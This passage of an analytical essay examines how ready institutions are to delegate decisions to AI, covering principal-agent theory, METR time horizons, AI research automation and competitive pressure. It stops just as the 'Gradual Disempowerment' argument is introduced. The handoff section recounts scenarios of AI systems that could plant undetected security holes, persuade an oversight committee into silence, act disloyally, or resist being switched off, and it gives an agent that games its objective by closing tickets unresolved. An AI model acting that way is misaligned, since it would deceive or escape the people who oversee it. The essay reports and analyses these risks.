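# Institutional readiness to delegate decisions to AI systems, compared with the pace of AI capability

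## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI system

Institutional readiness is an institution's ability to set a mandate for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, check its decisions, hear appeals against them, assign responsibility for the results and take back the decisions it has delegated. It is usually measured against the pace at which AI systems improve. Nearly all member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have adopted AI in some form. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), written by officials from several of these governments, says that systems that used to support decisions are starting to act in pursuit of goals, and that these capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

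Delegation means giving another party authority to decide within a mandate, while someone else remains answerable for the result. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that whoever delegates assigns authority and responsibility as well as work, and so has to settle who accounts for the outcome. A system that approves or refuses spending under a budget exercises delegated authority, whereas a spreadsheet that adds up the budget only performs a task.

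### The principal-agent relation

Economists analyse delegation as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and usually knows more about the work. In their classic 1976 treatment, Michael Jensen and William Meckling called the costs of this arrangement "agency costs". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises these as the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on binding itself to the principal's interests (bonding), and the residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent still decides differently from how the principal would have. More monitoring reduces the residual loss, but a principal who checks everything may save little effort by delegating.

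Delegating to people can also lead to large losses. Barings, a 230-year-old bank, collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson gained control of both the trading and the office that recorded it, with nobody clearly responsible for supervising him. Spinellis notes in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that the inquiry blamed management for failing to understand the activity and separate the duties, not delegation itself.

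An AI agent's actions can diverge from what its principal wants, even though the agent has no bonus to earn. The principal can never write down the whole objective, and the agent optimises the part that is written down. For example, an agent told to resolve customer tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent may also act on information that the principal never sees and would have rejected, such as a claim on a vendor's website.

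In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, which customers to target, or whether the agent may hire others to help. Human agents also receive incomplete instructions, and the common law requires them to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to ask. They must also disclose material facts that they know or should know. This duty to disclose is awkward to apply to an AI system because establishing what a model "knows", and whether it reports this accurately, remains an open scientific question.

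How much this matters depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues single out verifiability, the ease of checking a result, and reversibility, the ease of undoing it. Relying on a mathematical proof requires little trust in its producer because software can check it, while relying on open-ended research requires a great deal. Tasks also differ in reversibility, since a principal can throw away a draft email but cannot undo a trade.

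### From advice to autonomy

An institution can delegate a decision to an AI system to different degrees. At the lowest degree, the system supplies facts or analysis and a person decides. At a higher degree, the system recommends an option that a person must approve before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. The system can also act unless someone vetoes the action in time, or it can act alone.

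Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, applied a similar scale to attacks. At the first level, a person deliberates about a target. At the second, a program lists targets and a person chooses one. At the third, the program picks the target but needs a person's approval to attack. At the fourth, a person has a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, the program attacks with no human involvement. Moving from approval to veto means that if the reviewer does not respond, the system attacks instead of doing nothing.

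*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. It classifies agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. Users tend to loosen the controls as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic nonetheless concluded from the same early-2026 data that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

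Delegation at the bottom of the scale can also give away more of a decision than it appears to. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, describes "agenda control", in which an AI system has no vote but shapes the options that people see. If a system discards one of four policies before a minister chooses among the rest, the minister has lost part of the decision and has no way of noticing. Boudreaux adds that each act of delegation may make sense on its own while thousands or millions of them add up to an outcome nobody chose.

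### Formal and actual authority

Who has the right to decide and who in practice decides are separate matters. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave the standard model of the difference. (Their "real" authority is the same thing as actual authority.) A superior and a subordinate look into a set of possible projects. The superior learns what each is worth with probability *E*, which rises with the effort she puts in, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she learns, she picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only he learns, she approves his proposal, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

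*u* = *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*)

The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, where *E* is the superior's chance of learning the facts and *e* is the subordinate's. If she learns them one time in ten and he learns them nine times in ten, his choice prevails in 81% of cases, although she could overrule him in every one. It is sensible for her to approve his proposals when she is uninformed, because overruling them risks picking something worse. Overload and urgency increase the subordinate's influence because they leave the superior less time to learn the facts.

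In the same formula, an extra unit of the superior's effort *E* gains her *B*(1 − α*e*), before the cost of that effort. This gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (higher *e*) and closer to her in aims (higher α). An overseer therefore has very little reason to check a highly competent AI system that seems to share her goals, and she will check it just as little if she has overestimated α.

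Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, gives a simpler illustration in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). A child king trusts a Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind.

Claude Code, a coding agent, used to ask its users' permission for individual actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% alone proves little, because most of the requests probably concerned harmless commands. Compared with the rejection rate for plans, however, people seem to use their authority over plans and approve single steps with little scrutiny. Anthropic responded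 by replacing the default prompts with an automated check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, which moved part of the formal authority from users to the system as well. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence, can make human approval an even weaker check.

### Decision handoff and trust handoff

Kokotajlo wrote about the vizier to distinguish two kinds of handoff to AI that people conflate. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if humans still formally approve them. In a trust handoff, AI systems could do grave harm if they chose to, so people rely on them not to.

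Programmers hand off decisions on a small scale when they stop thinking about file structures, give Claude a high-level goal and accept whatever it suggests unless the suggestion is obviously insane. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a much larger handoff. In July 2028, an American system named Safer-4 negotiates and implements a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human Oversight Committee formally commands Safer-4, but its members no longer object, because every time they did, the system patiently persuaded them that they were wrong.

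A small example of trust handoff is a programmer who has let Claude write most of a codebase. The programmer relies on Claude not having planted security holes, which it could have done without the programmer noticing. A large example comes from September 2027 in the same scenario, when thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 work inside an AI company, where they help to secure the company's network and design their successor. If Agent-4 is disloyal, the company is doomed, and quite plausibly so is the rest of the world.

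One kind of handoff can happen without the other. Kokotajlo compares this to a nonprofit's board choosing a chief executive. The board may reject a candidate who is entirely honest and would leave if dismissed, because the candidate's values or appetite for risk would take the organisation in a direction the board does not want. In the reverse case, AI systems would make every important decision but be monitored so tightly that they could not seize control. Kokotajlo finds that hard to imagine and expects trust handoff to come first, possibly long before the other. One reader suggested a further category, "epistemic handoff", for a president who makes every decision personally but relies on briefings written by Agent-4.

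A commenter on the post, Onni, objected that "trust handoff" is too vague to be useful. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed off trust. Kokotajlo also seems to classify diverse AI systems that watch one another both as a way of never handing off trust and as an extreme form of handing it off. Without a line between the two, nobody could show that a prediction of trust handoff in a given year was wrong. The vagueness also lets a speaker retreat to a modest claim (in any automated economy, the AI systems could take over if they all colluded) and later return to a bold one (a very risky handoff is inevitable). Onni would rather ask how much oversight exists, how carefully people have designed the checks, and how concentrated power is in a single AI system. Kokotajlo denied that the concepts are unfalsifiable but agreed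 that they should be easier to measure, and asked for better terms.

The objection is weaker against decision handoff, which can be roughly tested by checking whether an outsider predicts events better from the AI system's views than from the humans'. Trust handoff depends on what systems could do if they tried, which testers can examine for a specific system and a specific harm. The small coding example already relies on Anthropic's evaluations of what Claude could get past a programmer. But the claim about society as a whole has no threshold, so anyone who puts a date on it has to specify the systems, the harm and the odds of success. The most extreme form of decision handoff is handover, the transfer of decisions about society's overall direction to AI systems. A dispute over handover broke out in late 2026.

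### How AI delegates differ from human ones

Spinellis thinks that much of the resistance to delegating to AI is a moral panic, and that managers should judge an AI delegate as they would any other, by the task, the controls and who remains accountable. But he also lists important differences between AI and human delegates, including that an AI agent can make thousands of changes before a person completes one. Kolt concludes that any human overseer would therefore need substantial resources to monitor such an agent at its own speed. Developers can have the agent log everything it does, which few employees would tolerate, but a person or another system then has to read the log.

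Running many copies of an AI system compounds the effects of its speed. A developer can copy a trained system as often as the hardware allows, so one misunderstanding can become thousands of identical errors. Organisations have traditionally limited how many subordinates each manager supervises, and Tomašev and colleagues call it crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many mistakes. The copies may also all change at once without notice when the supplier alters the underlying model.

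Agents running on the same model also tend to make the same errors. In an experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions in a joint market. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their accuracy of 67.6% was no better than a single agent's 70.2%. If the errors of *N* forecasters correlate at ρ, the group is equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. In separate runs across four model families, ρ averaged 0.68 for agents on the same model.

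Buying models from several suppliers reduces the risk of shared errors less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Some of that correlation is an artefact, because a surprising event makes all forecasters, including humans, wrong in the same direction. Better evidence comes from work cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), where models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. If an institution uses one model to check another, the second may therefore repeat the first one's error instead of catching it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a failure in which one unusual input causes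 every agent to err at once, and their agreement makes the error look reliable.

Finally, an AI system bears no liability. A human agent who abuses a mandate may lose money, a licence or their freedom, and that risk deters many from doing so. Kolt sees no obvious way to make such penalties effective against an AI agent, and warns against building one that cares about its own wealth or freedom. Caring about wealth would set it at odds with its principal, and caring about freedom might lead it to resist being switched off. Under English law, AI has no legal personality and cannot be held responsible, though people and businesses that use it can, according to a UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, warns of "liability gaps", in which an autonomous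 system causes harm and no person is liable for it. One response would be to grant AI systems some form of legal personality. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) notes that the Law Commission's paper calls this a "potentially radical option" but does not propose it.

### The argument from timing

The concern that institutions will delegate consequential decisions to AI systems before they can do so safely depends on four premises, all of which must be true. For example, if an institution can refuse to delegate without serious consequences, it can wait until it is ready.

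1. AI systems will soon decide well enough to be worth using in consequential matters.
2. Refusing to use them will then become impracticable. Delegation becomes a practical necessity when refusal costs an institution more than it can bear, whatever it would prefer.
3. Delegating safely requires institutional abilities that are now mostly missing.
4. Building those abilities takes longer than the time that remains before refusal becomes impracticable.

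## How soon AI systems will be able to take over consequential decisions

Arguments for the first premise, that AI systems will soon decide well enough, usually rely on a capability timeline, an estimate of when AI systems will be able to do given kinds of work at a given reliability. Many of these timelines use measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

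### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what scores on existing benchmarks meant for real work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers first pay professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length:

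*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's long tasks are typically like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

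METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, at 6 hours 34 minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, at 11 hours 59 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites an estimate of at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

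The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on the starting year. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon doubles every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. These figures date from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that March.

METR's estimates of how quickly time horizons double are more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. Of the 31 tasks that METR expected to take people eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A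 model with a reported horizon of 12 hours might therefore have a true horizon as short as about 5 hours or as long as about 28. Including people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28–47%.

### What a 50% horizon implies at higher reliability

An office that decides benefit claims could not use a system that gets half of them wrong, so for delegation, the length of task a system can complete with 99% reliability matters more than the length it can complete with 50%. METR reports these time horizons only at 50% and 80%, but two points are enough to fix a logistic curve, which can be used to estimate the horizon at 99%.

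Under the formula above, the odds of success equal (*h*/*t*)^β. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, then 5^β = 4 and β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which requires *h*/*t* to be 99^(1/β), or about 207. A 24-hour horizon at 50% therefore implies a horizon of about 7 minutes at 99%.

The gap between the two horizons is larger than this in METR's published estimates. The 80% horizon is a seventh to a tenth of the 50% horizon, so reliability improves more slowly as tasks get shorter. The last column below shows the same calculation for three models.

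| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 | 35 seconds |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 8.3 | 21 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 19 seconds |

With the slope for Opus 4.6, a 24-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to 38 seconds at 99%.

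The estimates in seconds are rough because they assume that the curve, which the data determine near its middle, keeps its shape far from there. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if one task in a hundred is faulty, no agent can score above 99%.

There is also evidence that the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, a small gain in ability could move the 99% horizon from one end of that range, which includes the 7-minute figure,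 to the other. The 80% horizon, which METR estimates from its own data, remains reliable. A model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time completes tasks of just over an hour 80% of the time.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at 50%. If they do, and if the slopes in the table hold, AI systems will reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about nine to eleven doublings after they reach 50%. That would take 2.3 to 2.7 years if horizons double every 89 days, and five to six years if they double every 196 days. Models passed an eight-hour working day at 50% around the start of 2026, so they would reach 99% on the same kind of work in mid to late 2028 at the faster pace and around 2031 at the slower one. These dates have all the weaknesses of the extrapolation, but they give a better idea of when delegation becomes reasonable than the 50%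 horizon does.

An institution may be able to delegate some tasks before agents' average success rate improves. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person a little over two hours. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An office that could recognise the first third in advance could delegate those tasks straight away. The staff who now do the work also make mistakes, so the standard for delegating it should be their error rate.

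### AI research inside the laboratories

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The AI companies' own research is a messier test, and the companies already delegate a good deal of it to AI agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, working unaided, finished 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved complex code for inference, the running of a trained model.

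OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI also still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. But they do less of the work around those decisions. For example, several teams no longer hold office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now provide much of that help.

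The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the companies' internal results discredit the usual charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared those results with horizons extrapolated from METR's data through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

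Part of this gap may come from the tasks rather than the agents. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible, which would cap any agent's success rate. Researchers probably also hand over harder work as their agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, an institution considering delegation will have work more like OpenAI's than like METR's test tasks. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks but reach 80% only on far shorter ones, so reliability rises as slowly in real work as it does in METR's tests.

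Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements and gives a snapshot of each from inside the company. They cover how much AI, rather than people, builds the next version of itself, how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do, and how the company divides its computing power. Any figure for the share of research that Claude leads depends on what counts as leading. Anthropic separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research. If an AI system did nearly all the engineering while people still chose what to investigate, its share of the code written would indicate far more delegation than its share of research decisions.

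The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

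The estimate that the pace has doubled is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so even seeing it may not settle the matter.

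If AI progress has doubled in pace, and if reliability has sped up with it, the delay of 2.3 to 2.7 years between 50% and 99% reliability would shrink to roughly 14 to 16 months. It is doubtful that the faster pace extends to reliability, because METR's evidence consists largely of tasks with clear answers.

Even a company with full access to its own data can struggle to tell when its AI models have gained a capability. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR reviewed the company's August account of the risks in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

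### Forecasts

Most dated forecasts concern the automation of AI research, which would speed up progress in everything else. The earliest dates come from people who extrapolate current trends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. He quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both acknowledge that the trend may not hold, and Mowshowitz lists ways it could break, including a decision by the laboratories to stop.

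OpenAI is aiming somewhat later, for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. This is a target, not a forecast, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in sounding close to reaching it, although it did announce its AI research intern on schedule.

Naam expects much slower progress than either. He does not offer a date of his own, but thinks that data from real work should replace projections of imminent superintelligence. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and says that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also points out that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

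Few forecasters attach probabilities to their dates, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* does. It gives a median of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By May, METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview had already passed the bottom of that range. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate suggests this was also too low.

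Several careful forecasters have recently been too cautious about benchmarks, while extrapolations about the companies' own work have been too bold. Assessments of the *AI 2027* scenario depend heavily on the measure used. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule, whereas Naam finds that the scenario's task lengths at 80% success are 111 times OpenAI's observed ones. Both can be right, because a company's models can improve quickly on well-defined tasks while its agents still fail at much of the work that its staff give them. Naam's comparison is more relevant to consequential decisions, since an institution also has to rely on the system in its daily work. A date for automated AI research is at most an early sign of when that will be possible, particularly if the pace depends more on organisations than on capability.

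### Checkable results and open-ended judgement

AI systems have improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well for mathematics and for code, which can be tested automatically. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes years to show, as when choosing a new research direction.

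METR's November update included tasks of this second sort. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Two tasks, both chosen for their relevance to AI research, can't establish how good models' judgement is in general, but they do show that a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement.

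How capable a system seems also depends on how its work is scored. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people assess the work as a whole than when automatic tests do. Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a maintainer. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A one-day horizon in programming therefore gives little idea of the horizon in, for example, planning law.

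Most consequential public decisions depend at least partly on judgement. A social worker who recommends taking a child into care never learns what would have happened had the child stayed at home. A planning committee that weighs new housing against a meadow has no correct answer to check against, and its members may disagree about what a good outcome would be. Nobody can calculate the 99% horizon for decisions like these until people agree on which decisions were right.

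Institutions can still compare AI systems with people by having experienced officials judge decisions without knowing whether a person or an AI system made them, much as METR's researchers scored the evaluations that models designed. But this is slow, and it measures agreement with the officials, who may all make the same mistake.

Many decisions also combine the two kinds of work. When a benefits office assesses a claim for emergency help, it can check a calculation of the claimant's income against tax records the same day, but deciding whether the claimant is in hardship takes judgement. The first premise is already close to true for the calculation, and an office could delegate that part while its staff continued to judge hardship. The evidence so far does not show when an AI system could be relied on to judge hardship as well as they do.

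## When delegation becomes a practical necessity

A benefits office whose AI system calculates income reliably can still leave that work to its staff. According to the second premise, institutions will eventually lose this choice because they will be unable to bear the consequences of refusing to delegate. Practical necessity in this sense is different from convenience. If delegating would save the office a fifth of its budget, the office can still refuse for as long as somebody funds the extra expense.

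Practical necessity is also different from a duty to use the better decider. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo imagines a hospital that lets an AI system make many decisions about patients because it has evidence that the system is more competent than its doctors and nurses. The hospital could keep operating without the system, but some patients might die as a result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that societies could make a grave mistake by withholding control from aligned AI systems, which reliably pursue what people want, because people are selfish and often incompetent.

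The duty to delegate exists only if the system decides better, but an institution under enough pressure will delegate out of necessity, even to a system that decides worse than its staff. Kokotajlo describes a similar case in which an arms race is about to become a world war and leaders put AI systems in charge because their other options look worse. He and his colleagues tentatively expect leaders to hand off trust too early, while the risks still exceed the benefits, and to hand off decisions too late, when the people in the loop mostly get in the way.

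### Where the pressure comes from

Some decisions must be made faster than a person can react. Many warships carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, because a missile flying just above the waves may leave the crew only seconds to respond. A captain who insisted on approving each shot would probably lose the ship. Parts of the financial markets now move even faster because of automated trading.

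Few consequential decisions are this urgent, however. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people can usually separate the fast part of a task from the rest. In a nuclear reactor, for example, a narrowly designed automatic tool handles what needs superhuman speed, while people keep control of the overall system. An institution may have to delegate the fast part, but people can take their time deciding what the tool is allowed to do.

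An institution may also have too many decisions for its staff. Google says that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. A person who judged one email every five seconds for eight hours would get through 5,760, so Google would need about 2.6 million people a day to check the blocked emails alone. It can delegate this work fairly safely because users can usually recover a misfiled email from the spam folder. Other institutions have more ways to avoid delegating. A court with a backlog can hire judges, simplify its procedures or make people wait, all of which may be painful but bearable.

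Competition also creates pressure to delegate, because an institution content to make its own decisions may lose out to one that delegates. When TikTok succeeded with a feed chosen almost entirely by an algorithm, its competitors came under pressure to rely more on recommendations too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this to happen across the economy, with firms that keep strict human oversight falling behind those that give it up. The pressure may start well before AI systems can do a job alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams are more efficient, they may win even when their work reflects human values less well.

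Finally, an institution can only refuse to delegate if it still has people who can do the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish endoscopy centres that began using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The 2025 study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop. Skills can also disappear before a system is good enough to replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training for it and students stop learning it.

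Delegation that starts as a convenience can become a necessity if the institution loses the skill to make the decisions itself. An institution that delegates to save money can reverse the decision in the first year, but ten years later it may have no staff who remember how to do the work. The institution largely controls this risk, unlike the speed of a missile or the behaviour of a rival, because it can pay to maintain its fallback capacity (the staff, skills and procedures it needs to decide without AI).

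### The delegation game

A simple game shows when rivalry forces delegation. Two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to delegate a class of decisions to AI systems or withhold it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B withholds | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B withholds, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by withholding. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by withholding. A therefore does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both delegate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain the other will withhold still gains by delegating.

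Now suppose that each competitor gets 5 when both withhold, perhaps because both benefit when the public trusts their industry. A competitor that expects the other to withhold gets 5 by withholding and only 4 by delegating, so neither has a reason to delegate first. But a competitor that expects the other to delegate still does better by delegating, because it gets 2 instead of 1. This is a stag hunt, in which mutual withholding and mutual delegation are both stable.

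How much trust the players need depends on the size of the reward. Let *p* be the probability that the other player withholds, and *R* the payoff from mutual withholding. Withholding is the better choice when

*R·p* + 1·(1 − *p*) > 4*p* + 2·(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p*·(*R* − 3) > 1

With *R* = 5, a player should withhold if the other is more than 50% likely to do so. With *R* = 7, 25% is enough. With *R* = 3, no probability is high enough.

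Even in the prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation if the game repeats. Suppose both players withhold until one of them delegates, after which both delegate forever. The player who delegates first gets 4 in that round and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If a player values each round at δ times the one before, withholding is worthwhile when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ ½. This works only if each player can see what the other has done, but a firm can't easily tell whether its competitor's managers still make their own decisions.

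The game by itself shows only that firms have an incentive to delegate. A firm that withholds while its rival delegates gets 1 instead of 2, and it may be able to survive on that. If it needs at least 2, delegation becomes a practical necessity as soon as its rival delegates.

Social media platforms face something like a prisoner's dilemma. A platform gains users by letting an algorithm control more of the feed, and it rarely faces consequences for the harm because researchers still dispute how much there is. Drone warfare in Ukraine looks similar. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which has pushed both sides towards drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

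Self-driving cars have gone the other way. Companies choose between deploying a system early and holding it back until it is safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the more cautious company has done better. Waymo deployed conservatively and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, has been aggressive without yet failing in the same way. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that people can easily trace a crash to the car's maker and regulators can revoke a licence, so the payoff from moving first is less than 4. Agreements can change payoffs in a similar way.

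Many public bodies don't face this kind of competition. A benefits office, for example, doesn't lose claimants to a faster office in the next county. If it has to delegate decisions to AI, the likely reasons are a high volume of claims, a shrinking budget or the loss of experienced staff.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit and colleagues extend the logic of rivalry from single decisions to civilisation as a whole. Their argument has six steps:

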